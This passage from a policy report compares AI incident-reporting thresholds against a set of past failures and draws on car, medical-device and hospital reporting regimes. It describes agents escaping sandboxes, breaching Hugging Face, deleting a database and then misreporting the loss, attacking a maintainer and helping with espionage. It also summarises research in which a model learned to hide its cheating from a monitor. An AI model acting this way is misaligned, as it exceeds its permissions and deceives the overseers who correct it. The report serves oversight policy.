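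None of these federal measures is binding. Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI system that has broken out of its test environment. A company that ignored the task force might lose the administration's goodwill, which could matter a great deal if it needs government contracts or approvals. But the task force has set no deadline in days, no required contents for a report and no penalty, so officials who heard nothing from a company could not tell whether it had anything to report.

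## Which changes to a threshold would have caught the missed cases?

Neither the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois nor the EU rules would clearly have required a report of any failure in the test set. The FRONTIER Act would have captured one of them. The table treats each text as if it had been in force when the failure happened.

| Case | State definition | FRONTIER Act | EU rules |
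|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Arguable | Captured | Arguable |
| OpenAI agents' wiki edits | Missed | Arguable | Missed |
| Anthropic's stray visa applications | Missed | Arguable | Missed |
| Replit's deleted database | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Claude-assisted espionage | Missed | Missed | Arguable |
| Agent that attacked a maintainer | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Bing's "Sydney" | Missed | Missed | Missed |
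| Grok's antisemitic posts | Missed | Missed | Arguable |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Warning signs before a school shooting | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-4o sycophancy rollback | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Psychological harm among ChatGPT users | Missed | Missed | Arguable |
| Grok's sexualised images | Missed | Missed | Arguable |
| ChatGPT leak | Missed | Missed | Missed |
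| Indexed shared chats | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Moltbook database exposure | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total captured | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total arguable | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |

Like Replit's agent, the agent that attacked a maintainer falls outside the FRONTIER Act because it used only the access its operator had given it. The EU verdict on psychological harm applies only to individual deaths and hospital stays, because the EU definition doesn't cover the wider condition. The EU verdict on the school shooting would become arguable if the allegation that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it proved correct.

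Nine failures fall outside all three texts, but many of the misses are harmless because the law was aimed at something else or officials could learn about the event another way. In the state column, the misses that show a weakness in the law are the wiki edits, the visa applications, the espionage campaign and probably the attack on the maintainer. In all four, agents did things that could be far more harmful another time, and the government could learn of them only if someone chose to disclose them.

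### The closest published test

Gomez and colleagues asked which of ten incidents deserved an international response. They drew 27 possible considerations from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, then reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order.

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military systems, take it out of scope?
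3. Did a model help with a mass-casualty weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to cooperate?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

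A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if no one has confirmed harm. Otherwise, an incident normally needs a severity of four or five and effects across borders to be escalated. An incident that falls short of this can still get an alert, which means governments should share information or offer help.

The paper's list of incidents matches its totals of five escalated, two given an alert and three discarded. The team escalated the espionage campaign, Grok's sexualised images, psychological harm among chatbot users and two Russian influence operations. The two incidents given an alert were Moltbook and the agent that attacked a maintainer.

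Two of the five escalations, Grok's images and the psychological harm, depended on the team grouping individual harms together. Both cases scored three in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining moderate scores across categories. If the team had applied the category scores strictly, both would probably have been alerts, leaving three escalations, four alerts and three discards. The scale is also poorly suited to measuring distress and lost dignity, and it ignores who was harmed, so a chatbot that reinforces delusions gets the same score whether or not the user already has psychosis.

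The three cases were discarded for different reasons. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, but nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets fell under the exclusion for military systems. In the school-shooting case, AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. The ricin case shows a weakness in asking about causation first. If the accused had used a chatbot, its developer would hold the best evidence, so an assessor who waits for proof of AI's role before asking for a report may never get the proof or the report.

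Six of the ten incidents are also in the test set. SB 53's definition misses all six, while Gomez and colleagues escalated three and issued alerts for two. International coordination is a higher bar than reporting to one's own government, so an incident that meets it should normally meet the lower one too. A national regulator might still have had use for a report on an incident they discarded. The three incidents they escalated are also the only three of the six that arguably qualify under the EU rules. With so few cases, this overlap could be chance, but both approaches cover kinds of harm that SB 53 leaves out.

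The test has limits besides its size. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them. The two Russian operations overlap, since the paper lists the same AI Incident Database entry under both. The paper's analysis reflects the law as of April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach, and none of its ten incidents happened inside a developer's own tests. The test therefore can't show how well the criteria work on the failures that have worried legislators most since then.

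### Changing one condition at a time

Legislators could amend a threshold in at least five ways. The next table shows the new verdict counts for each change on its own. Each cell gives the number of cases captured, arguable and missed, in that order.

| Change | State definition | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 1 / 15 | 0 / 5 / 11 |
| Require no harm for loss of control or weight theft | 1 / 2 / 13 | 0 / 7 / 9 |
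| Include testing and internal use | 0 / 1 / 15 | 0 / 5 / 11 |
| Include near misses | 0 / 3 / 13 | 1 / 10 / 5 |
| Judge related events together | 0 / 1 / 15 | 1 / 5 / 10 |
| Widen who must report | 0 / 1 / 15 | 0 / 8 / 8 |

#### Dropping the harm requirement

This is the only change that turns a state verdict into "captured", and it gives the same results as the FRONTIER Act. The EU definition has no trigger for loss of control, so legislators would have to add one. Even then, the Hugging Face breach would remain arguable because it is unclear whether Article 55 covers unreleased models.

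The table can't show whether the change would catch stolen weights, because the test set includes no such theft. That absence reflects a gap in the public record and isn't a reason to keep the injury condition. Arnold and Llerena propose that, "at the very least", model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm.

#### Including testing and internal use

Extending the thresholds to internal use would gain nothing on its own. The state laws already cover internal use, and they missed the Hugging Face case because of how their triggers are worded. In the EU, the change would remove the objection about unreleased models but would not settle whether a cybersecurity breach is enough by itself to require a report.

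The result is better evidence of how conditions combine than of the value of covering tests. If the EU made this change and also added a trigger for loss of control that doesn't require harm, the Hugging Face breach would go from arguably captured to captured. Either amendment alone would resolve only one of the two doubts.

#### Including near misses

A near miss here is an event that could plausibly have caused one of the harms a definition already lists. The state definition lists few harms, so including near misses would add only two arguable cases. Anthropic's false homicide tip could have sent armed police to somebody's door. The espionage campaign could have turned into sabotage, and whether it qualified would then depend on whether the hackers' few decisions amounted to "meaningful human oversight".

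The change would affect many more cases under the EU's threshold, which lists more harms. The GPT-4o update would be captured, since a chatbot that congratulates people for stopping their medication could easily put one of them in hospital. The wiki edits, the visa applications, Replit's deletion, the attack on the maintainer and Sydney's threats would become arguable cases.

This change moves more cases than any other in the table, but five of the six it moves in the EU end up arguable, because two careful companies might apply "could plausibly have caused" differently to the same event. Legislators can tighten the phrase. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, covers a near miss only if harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. Replit's deletion illustrates the idea, since the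 customer recovered the data after the agent had wrongly told him it was gone. A harmful request that the model refused would not count.

#### Judging related events together

Adding harms together would not change the state column. Even if California counted every death linked to ChatGPT together, its definition of catastrophic risk would still require the model to do one of the listed acts. In the EU, Grok's sexualised images would be captured, because the main doubt was whether thousands of pictures formed one incident, though the question of which model generated them would remain. The GPT-4o update would become arguable, because many mild harms might together amount to a serious one.

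Aggregation could also have linked the wiki edits to the Hugging Face breach, since both involved unauthorised message boards. But the link became visible only after the break-in, too late for a report about the wiki edits to serve as a warning.

#### Widening who must report

Matias and Zhang propose that New York drop the compute threshold and extend the reporting duty along the supply chain. This would make companies like Replit responsible for reporting, but only for events that qualify. Neither Replit's agent nor Air Canada's chatbot injured anyone, so their failures still wouldn't qualify and the state column doesn't change.

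If the EU extended the reporting duty from models to every company running an AI service, the three data leaks would arguably qualify. A leak can infringe data protection law, and it would matter less that the fault lay in ordinary code. Privacy law already covers most of the same issues, so officials would gain less from these reports than their number suggests.

#### The cases that no change reaches

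Twelve of the sixteen cases stay missed under the state definition whichever single change legislators choose. Making all five changes at once would help a little, because they interact. If loss of control did not require an injury and near misses counted, an agent that ignores a code freeze or attacks a stranger would arguably be a near miss for loss of control. Replit's deletion and the attack on the maintainer would then become arguable, for a total of one captured, five arguable and ten missed.

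Those ten involve speech, psychological harm, privacy, money or a decision made by people. None of the five changes affects the kinds of harm the law recognises, and a law about catastrophes may have good reason to leave these out. Across both columns, only two cases are still missed after every change: Air Canada's chatbot, where the harm was small, and the warning signs before the school shooting, where the AI system worked and managers decided not to call the police.

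### What GovAI's recommendations would add

Only the first two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September 2026 brief determine which events meet the threshold. The other five affect whether officials hear of an event or what they learn once they do.

| Recommendation | Case it would help most |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Visa applications, GPT-4o update |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Hugging Face breach, in the EU |
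| Require independent investigations of serious events | Hugging Face breach |
| Make agents easier to trace | Attack on the maintainer |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Attack on the maintainer |
| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | Psychological harm among ChatGPT users |
| Require plans to fix failures, then check them | Grok's antisemitic posts |

In the attack on the maintainer, tracing has to come first because investigators can use preserved data only once they know whose data to ask for.

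The last recommendation could have mattered for Grok, which failed in May 2025, two months before it praised Hitler. If xAI had been required to give a regulator a plan after the May failure, someone outside the company could have asked in June whether xAI had changed how it tested updates.

GovAI also points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's notification to the AI Office could therefore have met every reporting duty without helping another laboratory secure its sandbox.

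### Three more precise definitions

Some other proposals are specific enough to apply to the test set, including the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill reached the House on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three weeks later. Developers would have seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission. They would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities, including ones that could speed up attacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models the law covers, based on their capabilities or other measures of risk.

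Legislators could also make it compulsory to report control incidents, which voluntary federal guidance defines as cases where an agent breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), counts implicit limits as well as explicit ones, and may also apply to companies that deploy agents.

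On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by having developers monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no other major AI company had yet called for changes to the law, which OpenAI had once opposed.

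The table covers the six cases in which an agent acted or did most of the work. The other ten meet none of the three definitions. The first column assumes that the Secretary had designated the models involved.

| Case | AI Incident Reporting Act | Control incident | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Captured | Captured | Captured |
| OpenAI agents' wiki edits | Arguable | Captured | Missed |
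| Anthropic's stray visa applications | Captured | Captured | Arguable |
| Replit's deleted database | Arguable | Arguable | Missed |
| Claude-assisted espionage | Captured | Missed | Missed |
| Agent that attacked a maintainer | Missed | Arguable | Missed |

The control-incident definition works well for the wiki edits and the visa applications because it depends on whether an agent crossed its operator's limits, which is easier to judge than whether a developer "lost control". Hoefer also thinks the visa case looks like a control incident. It is less clear that the definition covers Replit's deletion, because the customer who imposed the freeze may not count as the operator.

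The definition deliberately excludes the espionage campaign because hackers directed the agent. This separates disobedient agents from hostile users, but someone must establish who gave the orders. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because an assessor can rarely determine it early on. In the maintainer's case, it remains unclear whether the operator ordered the attack, so the verdict can only be "arguable".

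The AI Incident Reporting Act captures the espionage because its threshold depends on what the model proved capable of, regardless of who gave the instructions. It would also require reports about capabilities that nobody has yet misused. Its exemption for tests is narrower than SB 53's. Behaviour that a test was designed to elicit would be exempt only if the model wasn't in production use and the behaviour didn't indicate what the model would do in production. If a test designed to provoke lying produced lies that the developer also expected in ordinary use, the developer would have to report them.

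Combining the control-incident definition with this bill's clause on cyber capabilities would clearly capture the Hugging Face breach, the wiki edits, the visa applications and the espionage, without needing a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Three of these cases are among the four misses that count most against the state definition.

OpenAI's wording closely fits its own accident but covers little else. It excludes an agent that attacks its developer, even though OpenAI's agents also took over one of the company's research clusters. It also excludes an agent that deletes another company's files without exposing anything confidential. It might exclude an agent that enters through a page with no login, as happened in some of Anthropic's break-ins, because there would be no security control to bypass. Any definition written after a failure will do well when tested on that failure, so the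 Hugging Face row is weak evidence for OpenAI's wording. The same verdict is stronger evidence for the AI Incident Reporting Act, because its text was written before the failure.

Monitoring may be the more valuable part of the request. California's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a duty to look for incidents would have started it sooner under almost any definition of "incident".

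### Reporting whatever changes the picture of risk

Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risk, rather than on lists of events. They suggest information that is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or exposes failures of safety and security. Loss of control or deception would still be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either.

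The Hugging Face breach, the wiki edits, the visa applications and the espionage campaign would all pass this test easily. It is also one of the few proposals that could reach the psychological harm among ChatGPT users without waiting for a particular death. The trigger is information and need not be an event, so OpenAI's figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania could qualify as soon as the company had measured it. (Tolerance monitoring would deal with the same problem by setting a baseline.)

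A company would find Arnold and Llerena's test difficult to apply because it must guess what would surprise officials who know less than it does. What surprises them also changes over time. Sydney's threats were startling in February 2023, but a regulator would learn very little from similar threats by a chatbot in late 2026. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will stop being worth reporting once people understand them, and they want agencies to have the power to revise the rules. Their test would work better as an instruction to the agency writing those rules than as a threshold for a company to apply at short notice. The agency could decide each year which kinds of events companies must report, for example including sandbox escapes but not rudeness from chatbots.

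They would also make the reporting duty cover more events when the required report is shorter. The state laws require little more than a date and a short description, so they could cover many more events than a law that requires a full investigation. If writing a report would interfere with containing an incident, the company could send a brief notice and add the details later.

### Reporting events that contradict a safety case

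A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write one about national security before releasing a frontier model. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case would be a reportable incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government.

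For example, a developer might claim that its model can't meaningfully help someone without hacking expertise to attack critical infrastructure. If the developer then found the model coaching such a person step by step through an attack on an electricity substation, the claim would be false and the event reportable, even if the power stayed on. The developer would have done much of the difficult analysis in advance, when it had months rather than hours.

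Older industries already report failed safeguards even when harm wasn't close. In 2024 an American nuclear plant notified its regulator because a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, though nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Biology laboratories must report an organism's escape from containment even if nobody came close to falling ill. A sandbox is also a form of containment, so a comparable rule would have required OpenAI to report its agents' internet access in May, whether or not it counted as "loss of control".

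As written, though, the proposal covers only publicly deployed systems. It would capture the espionage campaign if Anthropic had claimed that Claude Code couldn't give hackers substantial help. It would probably miss the visa applications and the wiki edits if they involved only models under test. It would cover the Hugging Face breach only to the extent that the breach undermined a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use. If they did, and claimed that agents under test can't reach the open internet, the last three incidents would all be reportable.

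IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes something similar for that earlier stage. Developers would write a risk report, including an argument that the model is safe to deploy, whenever they started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If OpenAI's research model had met that description, the duty to report would have begun before any agent misbehaved and would not have depended on anyone noticing the misbehavior.

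An event can contradict a safety case only if the case makes a relevant claim, so companies have a reason to claim as little as possible. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and it probably wouldn't have claimed that GPT-4o was free of it. Ortega suggests that the government review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims catch more events, but someone must decide how much evidence "weakens" them, which brings back the vagueness that the proposal was meant to remove. Ortega doesn't set that standard, and until a regulator does, a developer could treat a single successful misuse as an exception that leaves its safety case intact.

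## What would wider reporting cost?

A threshold low enough to catch the wiki edits or the visa applications would also produce many reports of events that had no further consequences. The engineers who know enough to write a report are often still trying to stop the incident, and the agency that receives it may have only a handful of staff. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its sandbox would help anyone who wanted to do the same. A company that has to report whatever it finds also has a reason to look less hard for problems. These problems are serious arguments for a high threshold, and regulators of cars, medical devices and hospitals have years of experience with most of them.

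### Crash reports on automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required crash reports from certain manufacturers and operators since 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold and relaxed the deadlines, for reasons given in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

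| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, automated driving only |
| Any other crash under automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
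| A month with no crashes | Report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

The one-day deadline worked badly. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes anyway. Several commenters said the rush made reports less accurate. Duplicate reports gave investigators little new information and sometimes confused them, because investigators couldn't easily tell that a report described a crash they already knew about.

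Many of the crashes were also minor. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 of them from July 2021 to June 2025. In about 60% of the crashes with automated driving engaged, the vehicle was standing still, and in 97% of the rear-end crashes another driver had run into it. IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by insurers, discarded a quarter of the records it examined because the event happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It then discarded 78% of the rest as milder than the crashes people usually report to the police, which left about one record in six. But the institute wanted to compare automated vehicles with human drivers, whereas a regulator looking for defects can learn something from even a minor crash if the software caused it.

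The remaining burden looks modest. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) projects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, from about 110 companies. At about two hours each, the reports would take 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the old rules, and cost about $2.4 million in labour, or roughly $250 per report. The projection may be high, since it assumes 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year, while Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 in 2025. Some commenters questioned the time estimates, but even if every report took ten times as long, the industry would spend about $24 million a year.

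In 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses because that would increase the reporting burden. It also considers minor "fender benders" less likely to lead to action. Its $1,000 property damage threshold is still far lower than those in the frontier AI laws, such as SB 53's $1 billion. The 2025 revision is good evidence against one-day deadlines and duplicate or empty reports, but it gives little support for requiring reports only after an injury.

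### Medical devices and hospitals

Medical device makers report on a much larger scale. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) central database, because the law requires them to. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined 4.4 million reports from manufacturers between September 2019 and the end of 2022, or roughly 1.3 million a year. About 65% concerned malfunctions, 35% injuries and 0.3% deaths.

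The manufacturers had 30 days to report. They met the deadline in 71% of cases and missed it in nearly 14%. Most of the late reports arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event. The remaining 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. A low threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a regulator hears of a problem in time to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, also cites evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of vaccine reactions.

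The usual figures on the frequency of near misses come from hospital research, and Wei and Heim draw on two sources. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Shojania and colleagues (2001) put near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event.

These figures measure different things. In the hospital study, harmless incidents outnumbered harmful ones by about four to one, but they outnumbered cases of major harm by more than 80 to one. The ratio depends heavily on how bad an outcome must be to count as harm. The study also covers only reported incidents, and staff probably report a larger share of injuries than of near misses. The figure of 300 is an upper limit. It also matches a rule of thumb for factory accidents that Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American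 insurer, published in 1931, so it may partly come from that rule. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI.

### How many reports could an agency read?

Suppose that in one year AI companies have 10 seriously harmful events, 3,000 near misses (300 for each harmful event), and 30,000 smaller anomalies, such as an agent opening a file it had been told to ignore. If the agency has five analysts who can each study 200 reports a year, about one per working day, it can study 1,000 in total.

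Most of these events would teach the agency nothing new. Assume that 100 of them are important: all 10 harmful events, 60 of the near misses and 30 of the anomalies. Assume too that in 300 of the near misses only luck prevented serious harm, and that these include 40 of the 60 important ones. The analysts read the harmful events first and choose the rest at random. (All these numbers are invented except the ratio.)

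| What companies must report | Reports | Important reports | Share important | Important reports read | Important events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm only | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 90 |
| Also near misses stopped only by luck | 310 | 50 | 16% | 50 | 50 |
| Also all other near misses | 3,010 | 70 | 2.3% | 30 | 70 |
| Also all anomalies | 33,010 | 100 | 0.3% | 13 | 87 |

The flooding objection holds for the last two rows. When companies must report every near miss, the agency receives more important reports than before but reads fewer of them, because it can study only a third of all the reports it receives. But the objection doesn't justify choosing the first row, where the analysts use 1% of their time and miss 90 important events.

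Analysts can also do better than choosing reports at random. Suppose companies first send a half-page notice of every near miss, and an analyst spends 15 minutes sorting each one. If sorting picks out 80% of the important near misses and wrongly picks out 10% of the others, the analysts have 352 reports to study, including the 10 harmful events. Sorting adds 94 working days, but the total is still less than half the analysts' capacity. They find 58 important events, more than in any row of the table. This method would not work for anomalies, because sorting 33,010 notices would take 1,032 working days, more than the five analysts have.

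The result also depends on the ratio of near misses to harmful events. At 80 to one, there would be only 810 reports, and the agency could study them all without sorting. The agency could also hire more people, though Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running compulsory cyber-incident reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be far larger.

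Companies would pay about $760,000 to file 3,010 reports at NHTSA's average cost per report. An AI incident takes longer to write up than a minor car crash, but even at 50 times that average, the total would be $38 million, shared among companies that spend billions on computing. The demand on key employees' time matters more than the money. During an escape, perhaps a dozen engineers understand what the agents are doing, and a company can't hire substitutes for them at short notice.

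### How companies could avoid having to report

A company can't report a failure it doesn't know about. A manufacturer's duty to report a crash to NHTSA starts when it has "notice" of the crash, which includes media reports, lawsuits and unverified allegations. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Both cars had been running Ford's hands-free driving system.

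The cars sent Ford data, but not direct signs of a crash such as airbag deployment. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that NHTSA's database probably leaves out some crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Consumer Reports argues that the notice rule lets manufacturers avoid reports by not collecting data. The Ford crashes show that this gap exists, but not that Ford left it open on purpose, since the company had designed its data collection for something else.

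AI companies could easily do the same. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins only because it rechecked old test runs. If each discovery like this required an urgent report and perhaps led to a fine, another company might choose not to recheck its old logs, or might delete them sooner. It might also drop the tests most likely to make a model misbehave.

If reports depended on a safety case, a company could also claim less in it, as Ortega concedes. Hardly any event could disprove a claim that the developer tested the model and found the results acceptable.

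The third way to avoid reports can look like good practice. Suppose a developer reports that its model tampers with logs, then penalises the model in training whenever a monitor catches it tampering. The reports stop, but the agency can't tell whether the model has stopped tampering or learned to tamper where the monitor doesn't look. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an experiment that produced the second result. The researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat on coding tasks in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer could cause the same problem without being dishonest, because training against the monitor is often the quickest fix, even though it leaves in place the reward that made cheating worthwhile.

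Companies also take advantage of exceptions in reporting rules. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The study also found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. If so, the harm prevented offsets some of the cost of reporting.

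### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Minimum testing duties**, which Arnold and Llerena favour, deal most directly with companies that avoid looking for failures. The NTSB took a similar approach when it recommended that new cars with partial automation automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. The idea is sound, but the evidence is indirect, because the Ford crashes show what can happen without such a duty, not how well one works. For AI, the duty should include tests that the developer hasn't trained against, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a fix removed a behaviour or hid it.

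Bommasani and colleagues instead suggest that developers could be exempt from some compulsory reports if they did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This would encourage testing, but it would lose reports about problems the tests had missed. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, had looked good in the company's standard tests.

**Periodic summaries** are already used for car crashes. NHTSA sets a shorter deadline for serious crashes and a monthly one for other reportable crashes. It kept both in 2025, when it relaxed the shortest deadline from one day to five. It chose monthly over quarterly reports partly because companies keep changing the software in cars already on the road. AI developers also update their models often, which is a reason against California's three-month schedule. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine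 their reports, so that a developer isn't punished for finding problems.

**Short first notices** are routine in other dangerous industries. According to Ortega, nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and biology laboratories within 24 hours of an organism's escape. Ortega's 24-hour deadline for AI is a compromise, because a developer may barely understand an incident by then, but the government may already need to contain it. NHTSA's experience suggests that a one-day deadline is worthwhile only if somebody at the agency will act that quickly. For example, an official who could warn other possible targets of OpenAI's agents would need the notice that day.

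**Confidentiality** has a mixed record. It helped aviation's voluntary system win pilots' trust, but when NASA ran a similar scheme for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, as Wei and Heim report. Some later left because they thought the scheme didn't work. A compulsory scheme wouldn't depend on companies choosing to join, so confidentiality would mainly protect secrets. But it can also hide details that researchers need. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the written description of a crash, and Consumer Reports and IIHS object because researchers use these descriptions to work out what happened. An AI agency could withhold the steps of an exploit and still publish what the agent did and which safeguard failed.

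Of these remedies, **limited protection for early reporters** is the least tested on companies. Aviation's waiver of penalties protects individuals who admit an unintentional violation. A company like OpenAI may worry more about a bereaved family's lawsuit than about a regulator's fine, and a regulator's waiver wouldn't stop the family from suing. GovAI suggests a pilot, which seems about right because little is known about whether such protection would bring in more reports.

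### Starting narrow or starting wide

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because criteria that are too broad "risk drowning signal in noise". They note that California has expanded its data breach law several times as new threats appeared.

NHTSA, by contrast, began with a broad order and narrowed it after reviewing thousands of reports, once it knew which kinds had informed its investigations. An agency that starts narrow can't learn this from its own files, because it never receives the reports it excluded. For AI, a wide threshold with half-page notices, limited to a year or two, would supply real numbers to replace the invented ones in the worked example, though California would need new legislation to try it.
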